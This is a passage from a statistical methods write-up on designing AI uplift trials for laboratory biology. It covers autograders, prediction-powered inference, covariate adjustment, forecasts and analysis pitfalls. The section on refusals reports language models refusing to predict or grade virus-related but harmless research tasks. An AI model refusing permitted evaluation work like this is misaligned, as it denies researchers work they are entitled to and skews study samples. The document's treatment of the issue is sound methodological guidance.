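That prediction depended on records of earlier visits. When the team gave the same model only data from the visit at the start of the trial, it explained 0.2% of the variance. An uplift study that measures how much people improve could have the same problem, because one pre-test measures a person's starting level but not how fast they learn.

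Tran and colleagues also warn that choosing the weight from the trial's own data can bias the estimate when a trial is this small, as it can with theta.

### Expert grades for a random subset

Autograders instead reduce the amount of expert grading. Everyone takes part in the study, the autograder scores all the work, and experts grade a random subset from each arm.

Access to AI can change the work that an autograder scores, so the score can't be treated as a covariate. If the AI arm writes better protocols and the autograder scores them higher, a team that adjusted for those scores as if they came from a pre-test would subtract some or all of the real uplift. PPI avoids this by estimating the average for each arm separately and then taking the difference. Each arm has its own ungraded work, so the average autograder scores on that work don't cancel in the difference, as the average predictions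 for extra people would.

With 100 people per arm, 25 expert grades per arm and a within-arm correlation of 0.8 between the autograder's and experts' scores, the variance is 1 − 0.64 × 0.75 = 52% of what it would be with the 25 grades alone. This gives the same precision as 25 ÷ 0.52 = 48 expert grades per arm without the autograder. The table repeats this calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation | Value of 25 expert grades per arm | Value of 50 expert grades per arm |
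|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 84 |

None of these values can exceed 100, because there are only 100 people in each arm. The variance formula can be rearranged to show why:

variance = σ² ÷ (n + N) + (1 − rho²) × σ² × [1/n − 1/(n + N)]

The first term comes from differences among the participants and would remain even if experts graded everything. The second comes from the missing expert grades. A better autograder shrinks only the second term, so it can reduce the amount of expert grading needed but not the number of participants.

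If the autograder's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the experts' grades, a team could recruit 100 people per arm and have experts grade 58 of them, and get the same precision as with 79 fully graded people per arm. That saves 21 expert grades per arm but requires 21 more participants. This would be a bad choice in a laboratory trial that takes up weeks of each participant's time. It could be a good choice in an online study where volunteers spend an hour writing a plan and a scarce specialist spends two hours marking it. A team can also combine the two kinds of prediction, adjusting for a pre-test to reduce the first term and using an autograder to reduce the second.

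The limited supply of ungraded work matters more in uplift studies than in most uses of PPI. In Chen and colleagues' example, experts classify pancreatic cells. The best model's predictions explained 98% of the variance, but with only 500 unlabelled cells, the number of labels needed fell by 61%, from 785 to 306. In their simulations, the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. To reach a ratio of ten to one, an uplift study with 100 people per arm could grade only nine pieces of work in each arm, which is too few to check an autograder properly.

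### An autograder that overrates AI-assisted work

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists several known biases of language models as judges. The models tend to rate their own output above that of other models, and they prefer long answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. Participants in the AI arm of an uplift study are likely to produce this kind of text.

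Suppose AI has no effect on quality, and the true average score is 5 in both arms. The autograder scores the control arm's work correctly on average but gives every piece of AI-assisted work one extra point. Experts grade equal numbers from each arm. If the team pools those grades, it finds that the autograder is half a point too generous on average and subtracts half a point from every score.

| Method | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
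|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade everything | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Autograder without correction | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| One correction pooled over both arms | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Separate correction in each arm | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The pooled correction doesn't help, because subtracting the same number from both arms leaves their difference unchanged. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the team averages all 100 autograder scores in each arm, it will find a statistically significant uplift about 94% of the time. Recruiting more people makes this worse, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong by a point.

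Correcting each arm separately removes the false effect on average. In the weighted formula, the extra point is in the AI arm's average prediction for both graded and ungraded work, so it cancels at any weight. The corrected estimate is noisier than the biased one. With 25 grades per arm and a correlation of 0.8, its standard error is 0.41 points instead of 0.28.

In practice, the autograder might add the point only to work that relied heavily on AI. If this is half of the AI arm's work, the average error in that arm is half a point, and a random subset graded by experts still measures it correctly on average. But because the error varies within the arm, the autograder's grades correlate less with the experts' grades there, so the autograder saves fewer expert grades.

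The experts should not know which arm each piece came from, and the team should choose the subset at random within each arm. If experts graded only the longest answers, or only those the autograder scored with low confidence, the simple average of their corrections might not apply to the rest. PPI corrects the autograder only to the experts' standard, so if polished writing inflates the experts' grades too, the estimated uplift will include that error.

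*Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* describes a way to estimate the effect in a new experiment without any expert grades from it, using the predictions of a model trained on a similar experiment that people have already labelled. This is valid if the predictions are "conditionally calibrated", meaning roughly that they are right on average within each relevant group, including each arm. An autograder that adds a point to AI-assisted work fails this condition, and without expert grades in the new experiment the team would have no direct way of finding out. Calibration may also fail if a newer AI system writes differently from the one in the earlier experiment. For an uplift study, having experts grade a subset of the work in each arm seems much safer.

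### How much grading an autograder can save

Dorner and colleagues studied the use of one language model to judge whether another's answers are right or wrong. They proved that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is at most 0.5. In that case, even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

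An example shows why such a judge adds so little. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge catches all ten mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, the same as if it had approved every answer. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true grades is 0.44, so using the verdicts can save at most 44% of the labels.

Agreement is therefore a poor guide to savings. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have almost any rate of agreement and still save nothing. An autograder that failed everyone in Hong and colleagues' internet arm, where 6.6% succeeded, would have agreed with the assessors 93.4% of the time, but its grades would have given no information about who succeeded.

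The proof also holds with "right" and "wrong" swapped, so it covers tasks that most people fail. If 20% of participants pass, an autograder has to match the experts' grades more than 80% of the time before it can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible savings on two standard tests of language models: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MT-Bench, in which people compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings were below half except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, and in one case pushed the savings slightly past half even though the judge was only about 5% more accurate than the model it judged.

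Those judges are now old, but the proof depends on how much better the judge is than the person or model it judges, not on how advanced the models are. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the judged model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. Current models are far better at biology than most novices, so an autograder for novices' written answers may do better than the halving limit. It is less likely to do so when biologists write a difficult protocol with help from a model as good as the autograder, because the autograder may miss the same errors that the model made. The limit also doesn't apply when checking work is much easier than doing it, as in a cybersecurity task that ends with finding a secret code. But a simple program can check the code, so such a task needs neither experts nor an autograder to grade it.

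The savings shrink further when few participants succeed. Chen and colleagues give formulas that convert an autograder's error rates into a correlation. Suppose an autograder passes 90% of the work experts would pass and fails 95% of the work they would fail. If half of participants succeed, its grades explain 72% of the variance in the experts' grades. If 6.6% succeed, the same error rates explain 47%, because a larger share of the autograder's passes are mistakes.

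Their analysis of skin-cancer images is a more extreme case. Melanoma appeared in 1.8% of the images. The best model would rank a random melanoma image above a random harmless one 83% of the time, but its predictions explained about 3% of the variance, so they reduced the number of expert labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. Predictions of blood pressure, which varies from person to person, explained 22% to 26% of the variance and reduced the number of measurements needed from 187 to between 142 and 149.

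### When there are few expert grades

The PPI++ paper says its confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, object that this is true only in large samples. The team has to estimate how much weight to give the predictions from the labelled cases, and that estimate can be badly wrong when labels are scarce, which is also when the method is most attractive.

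Mani and colleagues calculated the exact variance of PPI++ for small samples. If results and predictions are normally distributed and there are unlimited unlabelled cases, PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the n labelled cases alone only when the correlation between results and predictions exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, where each half of the labelled cases sets the weight for the other half, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2).

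| Labelled cases | Correlation needed | Correlation needed with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | Never helps |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

PPI++ only breaks even at these points, so a worthwhile gain needs a higher correlation. With cross-fitting, useless predictions raise the variance by 2/(n − 2), or about 9% with 25 labelled cases.

The thresholds can also be too low for real data. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on protein data, using predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. PPI++ needed about 10 labelled cases to improve the estimate, or about 20 with cross-fitting, whereas the bell-curve rule implies that four would be enough, or eight with cross-fitting.

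In the example with 100 people and 25 expert grades per arm, the value of 48 holds only if the team knows the best weight. If scores follow bell curves and the team estimates the weight from the 25 grades, the value of those grades falls to about 44, or about 41 with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting may still be worthwhile, because using the same grades twice can bias the estimate and make its confidence interval too narrow.

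Chen and colleagues found that their planning formulas were least accurate with fewer than about 25 labelled cases. For a yes-or-no outcome with 20 labels and very accurate predictions, the formula overstated the power by about 10%. A team that plans to grade so few cases should simulate the study instead of relying on the formula.

Mani and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range for the predictions' accuracy in advance, then calculating which method has the lowest variance across that range. In their example with yes-or-no outcomes and 20 labelled cases, the best method was PPI, PPI++ or using the labelled cases alone, depending on the accuracy. With 50 labelled cases, PPI++ was best across the whole range.

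## What makes a prediction fit to use

People call a prediction "valid" when it meets any one of three separate requirements.

| What a prediction needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Assignment to an arm cannot have affected it | The estimated uplift is biased |
| The model behind it did not learn from the same person's result | The confidence interval is usually too narrow |
| It is higher for people who do better than others in their arm | The study saves nothing |

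A prediction that ranks people badly only wastes the team's effort. But if assignment to a group has affected the prediction, adjusting for it can bias the uplift estimate, even if the prediction is accurate. High accuracy can be a warning sign, because it may mean the prediction draws on what people did during the trial, which often predicts their outcomes better than anything measured beforehand.

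### Wrong on average but useful

A covariate can meet all of these requirements without being right on average. Suppose four people in the same arm take a test marked out of 100, and two models predict their scores.

| Participant | Real score | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Average | 45 | 75 | 45 |

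Forecast A is 30 points too high for everyone, but it accounts for all the differences between these people's scores. If the error is the same in the other arm, it cancels when the arms are compared. Forecast B has the right average and spread, but its correlation with the real scores is zero, so adjusting for it would not make the estimate more precise.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, make the same point about simulated people. Shuffling the simulated answers among the people within each arm would leave the simulated treatment effect unchanged but remove all information about individuals.

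### When the Active Site measures were taken

A covariate's error is the same on average in both arms only if the covariate was fixed before assignment. In Active Site's trial of 153 novices, Hong and colleagues randomized everyone in one batch before the first laboratory session, and only later took several measures that look like natural covariates.

| Measure | When | Could AI access have changed it? |
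|---|---|---|
| Age, education, field of study | Session 5 | No |
| Biology experience, confidence, opinion of AI | Session 5 | Possibly |
| Pipetting task | From session 1 | Yes |
| Tokens used (the amount of text exchanged with the AI) | Throughout | Only the AI arm has any |
| Nonverbal reasoning | End of the study | Probably not much, but only 127 people took the test |

AI access had already changed the results of the pipetting task, which is the most tempting one to adjust for because it measures how well each person handles laboratory equipment. The median participant passed after about two days and five attempts in the AI arm, compared with three days and eight attempts in the internet arm. The task is unsafe to adjust for even though the shares who eventually passed were much closer, at 82% and 78% according to Active Site.

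Participants completed the "baseline" surveys after spending up to 16 hours in the laboratory, by which time more than half of each arm had passed the pipetting task. Those four sessions could have changed how people rated their pipetting experience, their confidence or the usefulness of AI, though not fixed facts such as their age. The arms' average answers were similar, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that access to AI had no effect on them. Hong and colleagues could have avoided the problem by giving a survey and a short skill test during the four-hour AI training session that everyone attended before randomization.

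Token use ranged from almost zero to 1.4 million tokens. If a team set token use to zero for the control arm and added it to the regression, the coefficient on the arm would estimate the effect of having access to AI without using it.

The reasoning test is a harder case because participants took it at the end. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably doesn't change how well people solve visual puzzles, and the two arms' average scores were only about one point apart on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. But the people who took the test were mostly those who had stayed. If AI access affected who stayed, an analysis of those 127 people would no longer compare randomized groups. People who had been failing for weeks might also have tried less hard on the test, which would make it look more predictive than if they had taken it at the start.

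The same test might have been a useful covariate if participants had taken it before randomization. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, which corresponds to roughly 7% or 8% of the variance. Reported experience with biology and with AI explained almost none of the variance.

### How adjustment can hide real uplift

Suppose that AI helps novices pass an early task, and that passing early gives them time to finish the whole project. In an invented trial with 100 people per arm, the results might be:

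| | Internet only | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the early task | 40 | 70 |
| Finished, among those who passed early | 20 of 40 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Finished, among the rest | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Finished, everyone | 26% | 38% |

AI raised the success rate by 12 points. A team that adjusts for the early task compares people with and without AI among those who passed it, and separately among those who didn't. The team finds no difference in either group and reports an uplift of zero. AI helped by getting more people through the early task, and the adjustment removed that effect. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

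Adjustment can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose that AI helps with the early task but makes no difference to who finishes:

- 40 people in every 100 would pass early in either arm, and half of them would finish.
- 30 would pass early only with AI, and 20% of them would finish.
- 30 would not pass early in either arm, and 10% of them would finish.

The success rate is 29% in both arms. But the people who passed early in the AI arm include the weaker 30, so only 37% of them finish, compared with 50% in the control arm. Among the rest, 10% finish in the AI arm and 15% in the control arm. After adjustment, AI appears to reduce success by about 9 points.

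The same rule covers everything a language model reads before making a prediction. If the prompt includes a survey from session 5 or a participant's chat logs, the prediction may reflect the effect of AI access, even if it looks like an ordinary forecast. Lowe and colleagues require the predicted results they subtract for each person to be independent of that person's own assignment. The team can still study pipetting speed as an outcome, because AI's effect on it is of interest in itself.

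### Models that have seen the results

A model trained on the trial's own results can appear to predict them when it has only fitted noise. Suppose a trial with 50 people per arm records 20 facts about each person, all unrelated to success. A regression fitted separately in each arm will still appear to explain about 41% of the variance (20 ÷ 49). But the real variance of the adjusted estimate rises by about 36%, because the regression estimates 20 useless slopes in each arm.

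If the team calculates its standard error from the apparent leftover variation, the confidence interval will be about a third too narrow. If the results and covariates are normally distributed, the false positive rate would be about 20% instead of 5%. Standard regression software can correct for much of this because it accounts for the number of slopes it estimates, but it can't when a team trains a separate model and enters its predictions as a single covariate.

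Cross-fitting, in which a model predicts only people it wasn't trained on, exposes the problem. Here the model would do no better than chance, and the team would see that the predictions hadn't helped. A language model doesn't need this check unless its prompt includes results from the trial.

### Forecasting the average effect

Forecasts of uplift trials have so far been poor. While Active Site's trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute began a companion study, in which 77 people predicted the success rates for all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. ("Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions.)

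| Group | Internet only | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but knowing virology doesn't seem to have helped people predict how novices would do.

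These forecasts would have been useful for planning even though they were too high. With the trial's one-sided test and 90% power, detecting a rise from 12% to 27% requires 116 people per arm, and detecting the rise from 8% to 16% that superforecasters predicted requires about 280. Hong and colleagues had planned for 75 per arm. If they had collected forecasts before recruitment, they could have seen that the trial might be too small.

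Overestimates are common in other fields too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore propose shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters, and show how such forecasts can increase a planned experiment's power.

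Language models are now good at this kind of forecast, at least in social science. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, simulating the participants in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave newer models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results. Forecasts tended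 to be better for studies with longer descriptions, so a team may get a more useful forecast by describing its tasks and participants in detail.

Most of these studies measured small effects on familiar kinds of behaviour. By contrast, the median forecaster of Active Site's trial was off by about half a standard deviation. It is unclear whether a current model would do better on laboratory work, where the difficulty may lie in details that a study plan leaves out.

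### Forecasting who will succeed

An accurate forecast of the average effect can help a team choose its sample size, but it can't serve as a covariate because it is the same for everyone in an arm.

Wang and colleagues found that a model can roughly predict a treatment's average effect without predicting how people within the same arm differ. They built digital twins of 2,058 people by giving GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 12 behavioural experiments. In one experiment, which tested whether the framing of a choice changes people's answers, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the people and 0.94 among their twins, but the within-arm correlation between people and their twins was only 0.003.

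The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028, which explains less than 0.1% of the variance. The highest was 0.26, which could remove at most 6.7% of the variance. The predictions in that experiment were the most useful for saving participants, even though the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. Even with unlimited twins, this would require a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), which none of the experiments reached.

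They then tried a question that should have been easier, about how much American Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. The models knew each person's party, which is directly relevant. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 ranked people best, with an average correlation of 0.22, explaining about 5% of the variance. In all three model families, newer models were closer to the real averages, but they weren't always better at ranking people. In the Qwen family, the correlation fell from 0.195 to 0.187.

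By this standard, the correlation of 0.37 that Arbour and colleagues found for green energy is high. A team shouldn't assume its predictor will do as well on a laboratory task. It can first test the predictor on people from a pilot or an earlier study, calculating the correlation separately in each arm. Pooling the arms would inflate the correlation if the predictor correctly predicted better results for people with AI.

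### Results in the training data

A language model may have been trained on the results it is supposed to predict. If it is forecasting an average effect, this makes it look more accurate than it will be on a new study. The problem is worse when its predictions are used as a covariate, because a model that has memorized each participant's result is reproducing an outcome that AI access may have changed. Adjusting for that outcome can remove real uplift, just as adjusting for the pipetting task could.

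Vivalt used several safeguards against this:

- She included only papers whose results first became public after the model's training data ended, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and the press.
- The models had no web access, and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but some for papers she had already excluded.
- She removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to about half of them, and the models still did better than the simple benchmark.

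Chou and colleagues likewise advise testing a predictor on experiments whose results can't have leaked into its training data.

For a new uplift study, the best protection against leaked results is to make every prediction before randomization, when no results exist. The team should save the prompts, the raw answers, the model's exact version and the date, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. Active Site did something similar for its random assignment, which it generated from a public source of random numbers at a time registered in advance. Freezing the predictions also prevents a team from choosing its predictor after seeing the results.

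### Models that change without notice

A company may update a model without changing its name. If a study recruits over several months, the predictions for early and late participants may therefore come from different models. This doesn't bias the estimate if each prediction is made before that person is assigned to a group. But the two sets of predictions may be on different scales, which weakens their overall correlation with the outcome.

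The simplest solution is to predict everyone's result in one batch. If participants join one at a time, the team should use a fixed, dated version of the model, or one it can run on its own computers.

Answers also vary between runs of the same model. When Vivalt repeated her requests, the new forecasts correlated with the old ones at 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and at 0.96 to 0.99 for the other models. At 0.90, a single run would explain about 90% as much variance as the average of many runs. Predictions about individual people may vary more than forecasts of average effects, so averaging may help them more.

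### Refusals

A model may refuse to predict how well someone would produce a virus, even when the virus is harmless. Lowe and colleagues studied much less sensitive topics and still got occasional refusals, but the model often answered when they repeated exactly the same question. They dropped the comparisons that still had no answer and divided each person's score by the number of comparisons left.

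An uplift team should test its prompt on invented participants and describe the task as neutrally as it can. It should also decide in advance how to handle refusals, for example by asking three times and then using the average prediction. It should not drop participants because the model refused. A refusal before randomization can't depend on the arm, but dropping people makes the study smaller and changes whom it represents.

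Refusals are more dangerous when a model grades finished work. If AI helps people write more detailed protocols, an autograder might refuse to score more of the AI arm's work, and excluding those protocols would remove some of the best ones. Experts should grade all the refused work, or at least a random sample from each arm, and the team should count the refused work in each arm's average.

### People who are better at using AI

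A predictor trained on one group of novices may work badly on the next. Hong and colleagues expect people to become better at getting help from AI, and in their trial 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The models also change quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a post about it published by METR.

A predictor trained on participants from 2025 might rely on experience with AI to separate strong users from weak ones. If nearly everyone has that experience a few years later, the predictor will no longer separate them, and the study will need more participants than planned. The team should therefore base its sample size on the correlation between predictions and outcomes in a recent pilot. Predictions of how people perform without AI may stay useful longer, since they don't depend on skill with a changing product.

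An outdated correction is worse than an outdated covariate because it can bias the result. Wang and colleagues applied a correction from one group of Americans to another, but had no human answers from the second group to check it. A team that uses an autograder can avoid this problem by collecting new expert grades in every study.

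## Keeping false positives at the stated rate

In a large trial, adjusting correctly for a prediction keeps the false positive rate at the level the researchers set, no matter how bad the prediction is. The standard error is calculated from the variation the prediction doesn't explain, so a worse prediction makes the confidence interval wider without biasing the estimate. As Arbour and colleagues point out, researchers therefore don't need to model how uncertain the predictions are.

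They tested this in simulated trials with 500 people, using forecasts for the control condition that were wrong by increasing amounts. The regression's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 95% to 97% of the trials. When the same forecasts were used in place of missing results, as digital twins are, none of the intervals contained the true effect once the forecasts were clearly wrong.

Those simulated trials had plenty of participants, all of them randomized, and used a fixed analysis. Real studies often fail at least one of these conditions.

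### Small trials

The simplest robust standard error is too small when there are few participants. It divides the sum of squared deviations in each arm by the number of people, n, when it should divide by n − 1. With five people per arm, this makes the estimated variance 20% too small. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also too low, because it assumes the standard error is exact. With five people per arm, the threshold should be 2.31.

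If results follow a bell curve, these two faults together raise the false positive rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 12% with 5 people per arm, 8% with 10 and 6% with 25. With 10 people per arm, adjusting for one prediction with a separate slope in each arm raises the rate further, from 8% to roughly 10%. Using better versions of the robust standard error with the wider threshold removes most of the problem.

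Prediction-powered inference has a similar weakness when the prediction model learns from the same few labelled cases used to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which a tenth of the cases had labels and the 95% intervals contained the true average only about 87% of the time. A test based on those intervals would give false positives about 13% of the time. Cross-fitting, or a standard error that allows for the fitting, brought coverage back to within about one percentage point of 95%. When the predictions came from a fixed rule, coverage stayed close to 95% even if the rule was poor, so the low coverage came from using the labels twice.

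*A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (2025) examines two older approaches. One treats predictions as if they were measured results, and the other, PostPI, applies an early form of correction. Neither kept the false positive rate at its stated level when the training and labelled sets were small compared with the unlabelled set. Both are therefore poor choices for a team with thousands of autograder scores and only a few dozen expert scores.

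Language models can cause the same problem if their prompts include other participants' results. In simulations by Ruan and colleagues, the resulting bias also made the confidence intervals miss the true effect too often. When the prompts left out those results, the intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time, but the smallest simulated trial had 400 people.

### Re-drawing the assignment

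A randomization test avoids the need for an accurate standard error. It starts from the assumption that AI made no difference to anyone, in which case every participant would have had the same result in either arm. The researchers can then work out what the study would have found under any other assignment:

1. Calculate the adjusted estimate for the real assignment.
2. Re-draw the assignment by the procedure the study used, including any blocking.
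3. Keep everyone's result and recalculate the adjusted estimate, including any slopes or models fitted to the data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, or go through every possible assignment if there are few.
5. Count the share of estimates at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

In an invented trial, six people have a forecast score from before randomization and an actual score from afterwards.

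| Participant | Arm | Forecast | Score | Score minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| 2 | AI | 40 | 61 | +21 |
| 3 | AI | 50 | 66 | +16 |
| 4 | Control | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| 5 | Control | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| 6 | Control | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The AI arm scored 14.7 points higher on average. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six people for that arm, and five of those choices give a difference at least that large, so the one-sided p-value is 25%. After subtracting the forecasts, the difference is 18 points, and the real assignment is the only one of the 20 that reaches it, so the p-value falls to 5%. If the forecasts had been useless, the test would have lost power, but it still wouldn't have given false positives more than 5% of the time.

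Opper recommends this test for trials that use machine learning to adjust for covariates. It can be slow, because researchers have to retrain the model for every new assignment. Predictions that a language model made before randomization don't depend on the assignment, so researchers can reuse them and repeat only the regression. They can also get a confidence interval by testing a range of assumed effects and keeping those the test doesn't reject.

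Opper also gives a quicker approximation, which calculates the variance from the errors of cross-fitted predictions. In simulated studies of 40 to 240 schools, the approximate variance was between 1% too small and 14% too large. Each comparison used only 100 simulated studies, so the true error could be somewhat larger in either direction.

The test guarantees exactly the stated false positive rate only if AI affected nobody. If AI helps some people and hinders others equally, the average effect is zero, but the test can reject too often. Dividing each estimate by its robust standard error before comparing them largely solves this in reasonably large trials. The test also suits autograders less well, because AI access can change an autograder's scores without changing the quality of the work, which violates the test's assumption that each person's score would be the same in either arm.

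Very small studies also have few possible assignments. The ten people in the Los Alamos pilot could be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.4%.

### Centring mistakes

A language model can forecast each person's result both with AI and without it. Adjusting for the forecast that matches the person's own arm is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the AI arm happens to have stronger people, whose forecasts under either condition are 8 points higher than the control arm's.

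| | AI arm | Control arm | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast with AI | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Average forecast without AI | 34% | 26% | 30% |
| Actual success rate | 45% | 30% | |

The raw uplift is 15 points. If the slope is 0.5, the correct adjustment subtracts 4 points, half of the 8-point advantage, and leaves 11. The result depends on what the team subtracts from each person's forecast before the regression, a step called centring.

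| What the team subtracts from each forecast | Difference between arms in the covariate | Adjusted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 − 26 = 28 | 1 point |
| The average for the person's own arm | 0 | 15 points |
| The whole-study average of the same forecast | 4 − (−4) = 8 | 11 points |

Without centring, the covariate includes the model's predicted 20-point effect, and the regression removes half of it from the estimate, so a real uplift of 10 points would be estimated as zero. If the model had predicted that AI would lower performance, the same mistake would produce a positive estimate even if there were no real uplift.

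Centring the covariate on each arm's own average causes a less visible error. The covariate then has the same average in both arms, so the adjusted estimate is still the raw difference. But the regression calculates its standard error as if it had corrected the estimate. This produces more false positives the better the forecasts are. A two-sided 5% test gives false positives about 7% of the time if the forecasts explain 15.5% of the variance, and 17% of the time if they explain half.

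Arbour and colleagues describe centring the predictions on each arm's average in the regression they recommend, although the equation they derive just before it uses the whole-study average. Their tables show the pattern that mistakenly centring by arm would produce. In all three experiments with published effect estimates, the regression estimates match the unadjusted ones to the last printed digit, while most of the standard errors shrink. But the arms' average predictions did differ. In the green-energy experiment, subtracting the predictions without rescaling them moved the estimate from 0.247 to 0.269, which implies that a correct regression should have moved it to about 0.257.

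This doesn't prove that the mistake happened. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted estimates do differ slightly from the unadjusted ones, and the intervals have the right coverage. Only the code behind the tables could show whether the mistake was made. The paper's conclusions would hold even if it was, because the green-energy effect is about six standard errors from zero without adjustment, the other two effects are not significant with or without adjustment, and the share of variance a forecast explains doesn't depend on the centring.

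The simplest way to avoid both mistakes is to use the same covariate for everyone, such as the forecast without AI, and centre it on its average across the whole study. A team can use both forecasts as long as it includes both for every participant. An adjusted estimate that exactly matches the raw one is a warning sign unless the arms were perfectly balanced.

A team can also test its code by re-drawing the random assignment a few thousand times, running the full analysis each time, and counting how often it finds an effect. This seems worth the small effort, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

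### Choosing the analysis after the results

In Active Site's trial, 53 of the 77 people in the AI arm and 42 of the 76 in the internet arm succeeded at cell culture. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | People included | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | Everyone | 0.059 |
| Two-proportion z-test | Everyone | 0.04 |
| Fisher's exact test | The 128 with near-complete attendance | 0.025 |

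The z-test that Hong and colleagues first registered would have given a p-value below 5%. They switched to Fisher's test while the arms were still hidden, and the switch weakened the result, so they were not searching for a better answer. But a team that saw all three p-values before choosing a test could have reported whichever it liked.

Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, testing each at 5% would give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for this because, in their view, each task is a different skill and a correction would be too strict. That is defensible only if readers consider each task separately rather than picking out the best result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by four, to 1.25%, and none of the three p-values would fall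 below that. Hong and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that AI access improved performance at cell culture, which is a stronger claim than the planned test supports. An exploratory analysis, in which the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02), gives the claim some support.

A team using model predictions can try twenty prompts, three models and several sets of covariates in an afternoon. Arbour and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning these choices can become a form of p-hacking, which means searching for an analysis that gives a significant result.

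Choosing among candidates this way does more harm when they explain more of the variance. In a large trial, adjusting for any of twenty useless predictions gives nearly the same estimate, so choosing among them changes little. But suppose that ten unrelated covariates each explain 5% of the variance and AI has no effect. A team that adjusts for whichever one gives the largest uplift will get a false positive about 9% of the time with a one-sided 5% test. If it can pick any combination of the ten, the rate is at least 25%, which it can reach by adjusting for the covariates that favour the control arm and leaving out those that favour the AI arm.

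Ten versions of a prompt usually give similar forecasts, so choosing among them should do less damage than this. But the team also chooses the outcome, the test and whom to exclude, and the effects of these choices add up. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent analysts reanalysed published data. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time.

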